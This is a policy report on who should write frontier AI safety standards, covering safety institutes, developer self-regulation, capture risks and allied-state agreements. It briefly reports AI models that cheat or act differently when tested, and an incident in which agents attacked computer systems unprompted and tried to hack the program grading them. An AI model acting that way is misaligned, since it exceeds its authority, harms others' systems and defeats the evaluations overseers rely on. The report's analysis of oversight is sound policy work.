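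Much of the advice concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. A tester who tries many prompts on the same questions and reports the best score will overstate the model's ability. The Network therefore advises evaluators to split a benchmark into three sets: a handful of questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. It treats these shares as a rule of thumb and notes that evaluators with a very large benchmark can tune on a smaller share.

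The size of the final set matters too. Suppose an evaluator splits 200 questions into 4, 146 and 50, and the model gets half of the last 50 right. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), about 7 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 36% to 64%. With a test that small, the evaluator could not tell whether the model was above or below a limit of 55%. Whoever writes a performance standard has to settle details like this, which ministers cannot do in a declaration.

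The Network also advises evaluators to check an AI judge against human scores, keep full logs, and look for models that cheat or that behave differently when the input suggests they are being tested. But the document leaves out most of the methods that matter for dangerous capabilities, including red-teaming, tests of agents, studies of human uplift and assessments by specialists. It also does not explain how to interpret a result. The Network says it will turn to agents next.

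The document is a pre-standard because it is voluntary guidance and sets no pass mark. It came out about seven months after the San Diego meeting, whereas an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months. That supports Fort's view that a small group of institutes can work quickly, although they started from an American draft and chose an uncontroversial part of the field. The guidance already has one link to regulation because, as the Network points out, the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Developers following the Code therefore have a use for guidance on how to achieve that.

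### Objections to a larger part

The complaint that institutes duplicate the work of standards bodies is weak when an institute supplies testing methods, because most national members of SC 42 lack the staff to run such tests themselves. It is stronger when institutes set standards together, because a company could then face one text from the Network and another from SC 42 on the same subject. Fort also expects the established bodies to resist losing their position. She suggests that institutes could submit their texts to SC 42 afterwards. This works only if the two groups plan the handover early, since a committee may otherwise reopen every choice the institutes have made.

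Another worry is that institutes both test models and write the rules for testing. If an institute's method misses a danger, its tests will miss it too, and the results will still look sound. The Network's guidance has a smaller, commercial version of this problem, because its examples of suitable software are Britain's and Singapore's own products. One reply is that people who have never run a test write poor rules for it, and the joint exercises did reveal faults that nobody would have found on paper. This is a good reason to have testers write the methods, but not to let them also decide who is competent to apply them. A designer can give that job to someone else.

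The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate organisation to accredit testers, meaning to formally recognise them as competent. It argues that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by developers or by testers the developers choose. This slightly overstates the problem, because the institutes also run their own tests, but the British and American institutes can test unreleased models only when developers let them. Araujo and colleagues found that this closeness to industry had been productive but might affect the institutes' impartiality. Developers might respond more slowly to the next access request from an institute that had proposed a demanding standard.

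The first two joint tests avoided this difficulty by using open-weight models. These are suitable for developing a method, but the strongest models are usually closed, and a method that works on Gemma 2 may not work on them. A legal right to examine models would be a firmer solution. Without one, developers could commit to providing access for a fixed period, so that they could not withdraw it during negotiations over standards.

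An institute's dependence on the government of the day is the hardest problem to design around. Within eighteen months the American institute was renamed twice and reportedly told to stop publishing some of its findings, and its officials were asked to report informally to the White House. Its technical work continued, and the Network's guidance of July 2026 depends heavily on it, but the government could still end that work. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a committee of the House of Representatives had advanced a bill to establish the institute in law and authorise its funding. A statute would make the institute harder to abolish, but the government might still be able to direct its work just as easily.

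Other countries can protect themselves by having the Network or a standards body publish the agreed method and by making sure at least two institutes can run the test. The method then remains usable if one government changes its mind.

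## Deciding what part AI developers play

Safety institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access, and anyone else who wants to write a test for such models needs the same access. Leaving developers out of setting a frontier standard is therefore unrealistic. But the standard exists to constrain them, so whoever designs the process has to decide which parts of it they may influence.

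### What developers have that others lack

To write a good test for a frontier model, a government would want to know how the company trained it and what the company's own evaluations found. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that much of this is a trade secret or know-how that only insiders have. Thomas adds that even if a government had the documents, it would struggle to hire people who could interpret them, because its rules on pay and recruitment are rigid.

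Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of them former officials from the National Security Agency and NIST, reach a similar view in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They say the scarcest resource is people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, and find that this expertise is increasingly concentrated in private companies. They also say that companies currently decide on outsiders' access one release at a time, under a non-disclosure agreement.

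Developers also hold most of the data on incidents. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack into the program grading them. Amodei says that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, the rival developer he runs. Anyone drafting a standard for incident response needs to know how such incidents begin and how long staff take to notice them, and the companies hold the logs that show this.

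The companies' commercial interests make their presence risky. Thomas gives two examples of competition weakening safety practices: Anthropic abandoned a guarantee about new model releases because rivals were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI cut the time it spent on testing before release. A company under such pressure has reason to prefer a standard it can meet quickly, or one that takes its competitors longer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related point about Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, which came when Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei may be sincere, but other people should still check whether his proposals happen to favour the leading company.

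### Company experts in national delegations

The most established way for developers to take part is through national standards bodies. A company's engineers join a national committee, which may send them to an SC 42 working group to help draft the text. The company learns early what is planned and can try to change the wording, and the public benefits from drafters who know how the systems work. Only the national body votes, and each country has one vote. However, a company with offices in several countries can place employees on several national committees, so this rule limits its influence less than it appears to.

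Few figures show how heavily companies are represented on these committees. Thomas says industry participants make up most of the private bodies that write the EU's standards, but gives no count. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published a count in January 2025 for JTC 21, the European committee responsible for EN 18286. It reported that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies.

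That is a majority, though a head count is a rough measure of influence. Some of the companies may buy AI rather than build it, and consultants work for various clients. JTC 21 also deals mainly with high-risk uses of AI, so the figure is weak evidence of who would dominate a committee on frontier models, where far fewer people have the relevant experience. A record of who drafted each clause and whose comments the committee accepted would be better evidence.

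A single company can also be present in many places at once. In OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company lists the groups it takes part in:

- SC 42
- the AI consortium led by NIST
- the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that it helped found
- the Agentic AI Foundation, which it also helped found and which works on AI agents
- the Appia Foundation, a third group that it helped found
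- the Coalition for Secure AI
- the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which works on labelling where images and other media come from, and where OpenAI sits on the steering committee
- the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical protocols
- the FIDO Alliance, which works on signing in without passwords

Not all of these groups deal with frontier safety. But if following one group properly takes half of a specialist's time, following all nine would take four or five people, which is a small expense for OpenAI and more than most consumer groups could spare for AI. A company can also take a proposal from one group to another until it finds a receptive one. This isn't improper, but counting seats on one committee won't show it.

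### Industry groups that write pre-standards

Developers can also write the first draft. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. In their joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to advance evaluations and benchmarks and build a public library of solutions to support best practices and standards. According to Thomas, who appears to count only Western companies, every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to the forum by April 2026.

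Through the Forum, a company can compare methods with its competitors and agree on a common practice before a regulator or standards body addresses the subject. The public can read methods that might otherwise stay private, but has no vote on them. Membership is voluntary and no government supervises the work, so a company that dislikes a practice can ignore it or leave.

The Appia Foundation, launched in June 2026 and hosted by the Linux Foundation, has a narrower task. OpenAI describes its planned output as open, modular specifications that turn international standards and established frameworks into practical assessment criteria. Independent assessors could use these criteria to check whether a model, a data centre or an application conforms to a standard. They could also reuse one another's evidence when several companies have supplied parts of a product.

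This work is useful because standards often leave a lot to interpretation. If a standard requires "adequate" safeguards against misuse, for example, an assessor needs to know how many attempts to break them count as a fair trial. But whoever sets that number largely decides how strict the standard is. If developers have too much say over the criteria, they could weaken a standard that a balanced committee had written, and few people would notice. The body that wrote the standard should therefore review the criteria before a regulator relies on them.

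### A self-regulating authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator of US brokers. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, developers would hand over their models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States.

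Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the differing proposals from the heads of the three leading developers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the aviation regulator, that could block releases from the day it was set up. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage. The plan from Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis required the least from the government at the start.

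In mid-September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on the Hassabis proposal, according to *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

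*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority's standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. In early December 2026 the authority was still a plan.

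Without government oversight, the body would lack most of what gives FINRA its force. The details about FINRA in this table come from Thomas.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every US brokerage firm, by law (more than 3,000) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders |
| Government supervisor | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can reject its rules | None |
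| Penalties | Fines, suspension and permanent bans from the trade | Not set out |
| Money | Industry fees, for a budget of $1.3 billion | Unclear; Hassabis expected most of it to come from industry |
| Appeals | To the SEC and then the federal courts | Not set out |

The lack of a legal basis also restricts what the members could agree on. Competition law limits agreements between rivals, and Amodei concedes that some coordination on the pace of development would be "legally challenging" without government support. FINRA avoids this problem because Congress wrote the arrangement into law. The authority could probably publish a test for biological weapons knowledge with little legal difficulty, but an agreement by three competitors to delay their next models would be much riskier.

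The companies are attracted by a common set of rules that they would help write and that could satisfy customers and legislators. The public would get common tests and incident reports sooner than Congress is likely to require them. The value of both depends on what happens to a member that fails a test, which the companies have not said.

Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by industry as a judge of international standards. The body's test methods could still be useful abroad as pre-standards if it publishes them in enough detail for a safety institute to repeat the tests.

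The companies themselves don't present voluntary standards as enough. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said that any industry-led standards would complement mandatory federal rules, not replace them. At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation on risk assessment, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access much like an employee's. He also wanted legal limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

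### Signing commitments

Companies can also sign a text without joining any organisation. Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They came from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Those that had not yet published a safety framework explaining how they would measure their models' risks promised to do so. Britain's technology secretary said the companies would set risk thresholds beyond which they would not release a model.

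A signatory gets credit for responsible behaviour and still writes its own framework. The public gets a published promise to compare with the company's conduct, but the company faces no penalty for breaking it. This changed in California in January 2026, when SB 53, a state law, began to require large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Developers still choose their own thresholds under the law. A process standard on what a framework must contain would narrow that freedom.

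#### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out more detailed commitments. Signatories write a safety and security framework before putting a model on the market and divide systemic risks into tiers based on what models can do. At least one tier must describe abilities that no current model has, so that the company plans ahead. Signatories also agree to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five.

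Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed by August 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. No large Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list.

A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by the law. Zhang and colleagues explain that a non-signatory has to demonstrate equivalent compliance by other means, so Meta gave up only a convenient way of doing so. This makes the Code stronger than the Seoul commitments, even though both are voluntary. xAI's partial signature also matters less for frontier safety than it might seem, because xAI signed the relevant chapter.

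#### Chinese developers

Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original Seoul signatories, but most Chinese developers have made their commitments within China. Seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024 under the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance. Zhang and colleagues report that the companies promised to assess models before releasing them and to keep testing them afterwards, including by red-teaming. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, which added a promise to better assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields.

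The Chinese and Western promises overlap on testing before release but differ more on disclosure. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results. DeepSeek would therefore have to change more to meet a common standard on reporting the results of such tests than to meet one on running them.

The Standards Authority is an American project and the Appia Foundation has American co-founders, so the two groups of companies will probably develop their practices separately for now. SC 42 is one place where employees from both groups could work on the same text, if their national bodies send them.

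#### The White House accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the newest American promise, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia attended the White House meeting. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord includes both internal and external audits, and that the administration was considering giving it legal force. If it does, someone will have to define an adequate audit. The planned Standards Authority, which would certify auditors, would be an obvious candidate, but its founders are among the companies that need auditing.

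### The capture objection

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. eNCA reports that he accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them and whose interests they should protect. Cohere competes with these companies, but his concern is common in the history of regulation, since large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small one.

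Thomas thinks this risk is smaller for frontier AI than for stockbroking, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars and compliance adds little to that. This argument is persuasive for companies at the frontier today, but it may not hold if a standard applies above a fixed level of capability. Cheaper models will later reach that level, and smaller companies will then face rules designed for much larger ones. A standard should therefore include a schedule for reviewing its threshold.

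Nguyen and colleagues are more concerned about money. They compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when the issuers of financial products paid for the ratings and an agency that was too strict risked losing customers. FINRA tries to avoid this by requiring its public governors to outnumber those from industry. But the same article reports concern about "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually shifts its attention away from the public's priorities.

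#### Wheeler's remedy

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, would accept AI companies' help in setting standards only if governments and civil society also take part in writing them and the results are enforceable. He made this argument in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), after AI executives proposed a common standards framework to the G7 in June. He also wants standards for how companies behave in the market, such as whether they give competitors access to computing power. He warns that limiting the work to technical questions would solve the companies' problems and let governments appear to be acting.

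Wheeler takes his models from finance. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering, and countries that ignore them can end up on a blacklist. National regulators enforce the capital requirements for banks known as Basel III. The committee behind Basel III dates from 1974, although Wheeler says G7 leaders created it after the 2008 crisis. The mistake matters little to his argument, since in both cases governments wrote the standards and had a way of making countries or banks follow them.

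Wheeler's two conditions belong together. Companies gain more from controlling the text of an enforceable standard than that of a voluntary guide, so they will lobby harder over it. If governments adopt only the second condition, they could end up enforcing a standard that the developers wrote for themselves.

#### The industry's case for speed

Developers reply that waiting is also dangerous. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would help build voluntary standards "with or without government support", because AI was advancing faster than the institutions meant to govern it. He acknowledged that frontier developers now largely set their own rules for managing risk. On this view, a shared voluntary standard is better than several private ones, even if it falls short of a law. With the federal plan stalled, that is a reasonable argument for starting work on one.

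Speed is a weaker argument for leaving governments out permanently. FINRA, which the SEC supervises, can make minor rule changes take effect as soon as it publishes them. The public then has 60 days to comment, and the SEC can reverse the change during that time. Larger revisions need approval first and often take a few months. An AI body could update its test questions by the first procedure and its safety thresholds by the second. This would be quick enough for most purposes and keep someone outside the industry in charge.

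Deciding who that supervisor should be is harder. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. The American safety institute's recent history somewhat supports this worry about political control. A supervisor that is independent of the companies may still be controlled by politicians, so a sound design needs independence from both.

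### Signs of capture

Capture rarely involves anything as plain as a bribe. In the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994, researchers noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock exchange hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, a habit that widened their profit on each trade. The SEC went on to demand more varied governing boards, with seats reserved for the public. The clue was a pattern in the prices that competition should have removed. In a standards process, the following patterns deserve a closer look:

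- No developer has to change anything when the standard takes effect. This can also happen when a committee writes down practices that are already good, so someone should check it against outside evidence of what is possible.
- Requirements become weaker between drafts after comments from companies, and the committee publishes no technical reason.
- The companies choose or pay the testers, or can withdraw access from one whose findings they dislike.
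- Public members of the board take jobs, consulting work or research money from the companies.
- The work keeps returning to subjects that suit the companies, while questions raised by others stay off the agenda.
- Costs such as fees and paperwork are the same for every company, whatever the danger of its models.

Any one of these may have an innocent explanation, but a government would be justified in refusing to cite the standard if several occur in a process whose records are also closed.

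### Safeguards

Limits on seats are the simplest safeguard, but the right limit depends on the voting rule. In a committee of 24 members where a text needs two-thirds of the votes, or 16, companies with 12 seats could not pass a text alone but could block one, because nine votes against it are enough. To remove that veto, the committee would have to limit companies to eight seats. In general, if a text needs a share *q* of the votes, companies as a group lose their veto only when they hold no more than 1 − *q* of the seats. In bodies that decide by consensus, *q* is close to 1 and seat limits do little to prevent a veto, so the chair needs authority to overrule objections that have no technical basis.

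The same arithmetic applies to the board of a self-regulator. Thomas would give every member company a seat and expects about a dozen members. Under a rule like FINRA's, which requires a majority of independent directors, the board would need at least 13 of them. It would be difficult to find 13 people who understand frontier AI and have no ties to the industry. If the companies instead elected three directors between them, the board would need only four independents.

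Disclosure makes it possible to check the other safeguards. Each participant should state who employs and funds them, and the committee should publish every comment it received and explain why it accepted or rejected each one. Consultants should name their clients in the industry, because otherwise a company can fill seats reserved for others with consultants who work for it. Thomas also recommends strong protection for whistleblowers, since a company's own staff are often the first to know that it is evading a rule.

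Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work into three parts and limit which of them developers can fund. Only neutral, non-industry funds would pay for the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers could fund shared testing equipment through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons. A separate body would carry out the evaluations. This arrangement directs industry money to testing equipment, where it is most useful because running tests on large models is expensive, and keeps it out of the specifications that decide who passes.

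Public money should also help other people take part. The EU already supports ANEC, the consumer organisation that worked on EN 18286, and a process for frontier AI standards could pay for the time and travel of academics, civil society groups and experts from poorer countries. An organisation gains little from a seat if it has no one free to read the drafts. These participants also need access to test results, under confidentiality rules where necessary, or they will have to rely on the developers' word on every technical point.

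Within those limits, a designer can let developers propose test methods, supply incident data, lend staff to technical committees and try out draft standards on their own models. Developers should not have the deciding vote on how much risk is acceptable or who is competent to test them.

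## Setting standards among allied or signatory states

If developers should not decide how much risk is acceptable or who may test their models, governments must. Several proposals from 2026 would start with a small group of friendly governments.

### Fort's signatory model

Fort gives the institutes more power in this model than in her other two. The institutes of the eleven Seoul signatories, or similar bodies, would agree on standards through the Network, apply them at home and perhaps submit them to SC 42 later.

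She rates the group High for responsiveness because it is small and its members share an outlook. She also rates it High for expertise, partly because the institutes could coordinate, feeding their own research directly into the standards and covering harder scientific subjects together.

Fort rates the group's legitimacy "Low", which is harsher than her explanation. She writes that the group's exclusivity might "slightly decrease" its legitimacy, and that the institutes' ties to companies and researchers might increase it in the allied countries. But she also expects resistance from China and the established standards bodies. Two ratings would be clearer, a decent one inside the group and a poor one outside it.

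Fort does not say how the eleven would vote, which is a problem because four of them (the European Union, France, Germany and Italy) share one market and one AI law. If each signatory had a vote and a text needed a two-thirds majority to pass, it would need eight votes, and those four could block it together. If the EU voted once for all its members, the group would shrink to eight, a text would need six votes, and any three could block it. The second arrangement fits the law better, since the EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models across the whole EU. But France would have to give up the separate seat it now has in the Network.

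#### The "AISI effect"

Fort calls the copying of such standards by other countries "the AISI effect", after the Brussels effect, the tendency of EU rules to spread beyond the EU. EU rules spread because companies that have to meet them in Europe often find it cheaper to follow them everywhere, and because other governments borrow the text for their own laws. Fort thinks the institutes' reputation would encourage copying, especially if the member countries made the standards binding.

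That condition is important because companies have little reason to change their practice worldwide for a text they can ignore at home. If the text were legally binding in a few large markets, a testing method could spread quickly, since a developer would rather test a model once than once per country. A limit on risk would spread less easily, because the developer could withhold a feature in one country and sell it in another.

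By December 2026 the members had not met Fort's condition. The Network's guidance was still voluntary, and the American institute's remit includes opposing burdensome regulation abroad. Copying also has practical limits, because a government that adopts a text still can't use a test for biological weapons knowledge without staff who can run it and a developer willing to provide the model.

### The companies' proposals in 2026

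#### Évian

Company leaders took the idea of an allied group to the G7 summit in Évian, France, on 17 June. Over lunch, they and heads of government discussed an international forum, possibly led by the United States, that could set standards for advanced models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested the forum. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for a US-led standards body that would cooperate closely with "the international democratic community". Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged the countries to "resist the temptation to splinter", according to Tom Wheeler's Brookings article.

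OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters afterwards that the countries and companies were uniting around a forum for democracies. He hoped its standards would help countries keep their access to frontier models. This was a company's account of governments' views. Access was contentious at the time because the Trump administration had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models the week before over security concerns.

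An OpenAI official said that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created after the 2008 financial crisis and Carney once chaired. The comparison is a poor fit for a forum of democracies because China is a member of the board.

#### Altman's forum

Altman described his forum more fully in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), it would bring together government representatives, independent technical experts and others to set standards and analyse models' capabilities and risks. Countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" would get the technology. Altman also wanted the forum to supervise the developers and protect them from commercial pressure to race.

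He cited aviation safety, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as precedents. SiliconANGLE identifies enforcement as the unresolved problem. Outsiders see little of what happens in the data centres where companies train their models, whereas inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant.

#### OpenAI's September plan

On 21 September OpenAI published a more modest proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. The United States would lead an effort to write technical standards for frontier models, building on the existing safety institutes. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, the work would run through the American institute, then still called CAISI, and national industry bodies. These organisations would consult academics, independent experts, and developers of open and closed models.

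Much of the plan concerns recursive self-improvement, OpenAI's term for AI systems taking over more of the work of developing their successors. The company proposed three subjects for standards:

- how to measure progress towards self-improvement, including how much research AI carries out on its own inside a company
- how people should oversee that research, including which automated processes should trigger an immediate human review
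- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity

The third subject is the closest to being ready because SC 42 is already working on incident formats. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, reports that OpenAI wanted this subject to cover incidents during testing as well as after release. Common severity levels would also have been immediately useful in diplomacy, since American and Chinese officials had discussed that same weekend notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

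Assessing how much AI research is automated would be new for the institutes. An institute can't tell from testing a finished model how much of the research behind it was automated. It would need the company's records of whether people or AI systems chose the experiments and wrote the code, so an agreement that covers only access to models would not be enough.

OpenAI emphasised that the standards would not be licences, mandatory reviews before release or approval requirements. Each government would decide whether to put them into law. This is weaker than Altman's forum, where a country that ignored the rules could lose access to the technology. Whether Fort's condition for the AISI effect is met would also depend entirely on individual governments. Also in September, OpenAI promised to argue for common ways of deciding when development should slow or stop. None of the three subjects includes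 a rule for this, though the measurements could support one later.

OpenAI's plan names institutes in Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, with the United States as leader. Compared with the Network's own list, it adds Germany and India and omits the European Union, perhaps because OpenAI counted only countries. Without the EU's AI Office, the group would lose the member best placed to make a standard binding. Including India would add a large country that signed the ministers' statement at Seoul but not the leaders' declaration.

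### Closed groups and open texts

Who writes a standard is a separate question from who may adopt it. The members of a closed founding group choose one another, negotiate the text, and later decide whom else to admit and on what conditions. Anyone who accepts the wording of an open text can sign it. This attracts more countries sooner, but late signers have no part in the drafting, and usually nobody checks whether they can do what they have promised.

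Fort's model starts with a closed group. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026, is an open text.

#### Who signed the Paris Call

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six signatory states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Four civil society organisations and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, also signed. The Canadian page describes the statement as open to new endorsements.

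A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added, but only nine companies, with Sakana AI missing. The wording also differs slightly. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the urgent priorities, and the Canadian text doesn't. Such a difference does little harm in a political declaration, but companies could end up in court over a missing word in a standard that a law cites. An open text of that kind needs one official version and someone to maintain it.

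The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

The table compares the states in the Paris Call with those in the other groups.

| | Seoul leaders' declaration | The Network | OpenAI's September plan | Paris Call, 10 November list |
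|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, France, Japan, United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australia, Singapore, South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes, as leader | No |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Germany | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Italy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Kenya | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| India | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bahrain, Finland, Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone | No | No | No | Yes |
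| China | No | No | No | No |

Only four countries belong to all four groups, so a proposal to make "the allies" the members of a process has to list the countries included.

#### What the signatories promised

The signatories made three main commitments. They agreed to build a common framework, supported by common technical standards, for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, and to share information about serious incidents and set up early warning systems.

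Signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold test protocols and tools. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Policymakers promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

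Other parts are much looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already picks its own testers can continue to do so. On incidents, the signatories only recognised the value of a common classification and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

Stanciuc reports that the French group CeSIA said the Call was too weak. The text has no deadlines, penalties, secretariat or common limits on risk, and it doesn't assign anyone to write the common standards. It does mention the Network as a body that can make evaluation methods more comparable.

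The commitment to follow recognised standards could still become important. If the Network agreed a test method and the British authorities formally recognised it, the companies that signed the Call would already have promised to comply. A standard written by the Network, which is a closed group, could therefore reach more developers through the Call, which is open. However, the promise would not be legally binding, and the Call does not settle which country's authorities count when a developer is based in a country that did not sign and sells in one that did. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are all in that position.

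### Can access buy compliance?

Compared with the Paris Call, Altman's forum would give countries an additional reason to follow its standards. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on what a country could get elsewhere and how much it trusts the offer.

The following model is an illustration. Let *A* be the yearly value of access to the group's models, compared with the next best models the country could use. Let *C* be the yearly cost of following the standards, *p* the chance of losing access if the country ignores them, and *q* the chance of losing access even if it complies. A country that complies can expect (1 − *q*)*A* − *C*, and one that doesn't can expect (1 − *p*)*A*. Complying therefore pays only if

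(*p* − *q*)*A* > *C*

If *A* is 10, *C* is 3, *p* is 60% and *q* is 10%, the left side is 5 and the country complies. If *q* rises to 40%, the left side falls to 2 and the country doesn't comply. It also doesn't comply if *q* stays at 10% but a rival's models improve until *A* is only 5, which lowers the left side to 2.5.

The American order of June 2026 showed that Washington can cut off foreign users quickly, which makes the threat behind *p* more believable. But it also raised *q*, because it applied to foreign users generally, whether or not their governments had followed any standard. Anthropic restored Fable 5 around the beginning of July, but an ally deciding whether to comply would still want a guarantee that the next order would exempt countries that had followed the rules.

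#### The Financial Action Task Force

Exclusion has worked as a threat in finance. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body that Wheeler takes as a model, began with sixteen members. In 2000 it published a list of fifteen uncooperative non-member countries and territories, including the Bahamas, Israel and Russia. FATF's members told their banks to be especially careful with business from these places, which made that business slower and more expensive. FATF added eight more the following year. By late 2006 every place on the list had changed its laws enough to be removed.

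Passing a law is easier than changing what banks do, and since 2013 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has also assessed whether a country's measures against money laundering work in practice. An AI forum would face the same problem if it granted access to any country that had adopted the required rules, because a country could adopt them without changing what its developers do.

The pressure has worked less well on countries with little to lose, such as North Korea and Iran, which have spent years on the blacklist. Members may also not want to punish large countries. In 2023 FATF suspended Russia's membership but did not blacklist it, although Ukraine had asked it to.

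FATF began as a group of rich allies, but China joined in 2007. Regional bodies now extend its standards to more than 200 countries and territories, most of which had no part in writing the original ones.

#### The Basel Committee

Central bank governors from the Group of Ten rich countries founded the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt collapsed. The committee's decisions have no legal force and it used no blacklist to spread its standards, yet more than 100 countries eventually adopted the capital rules that members from a dozen countries had agreed in 1988.

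Access to foreign markets was also a reason to adopt the Basel rules. A foreign bank that wanted to open in New York or London had to satisfy regulators there that its home country supervised it properly, and following the rules helped to show that. Many of the countries that copied the rules had few of the large international banks the rules were designed for, so some probably took on more complexity than they needed. China, India and Brazil joined the Basel Committee in 2009, thirty-five years after it was founded.

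The Basel Committee has less influence over its most powerful members. The European Union, Britain and the United States all missed its January 2023 deadline for implementing the final parts of Basel III.

#### What carries over to AI

Basel's history supports Fort's idea of the AISI effect and the condition she attaches to it. A small group wrote the rules, its members made them binding at home, and others followed because they wanted to do business in those members' countries. OpenAI's September plan resembles the first step, writing the rules in a small group, but leaves each government to make them binding.

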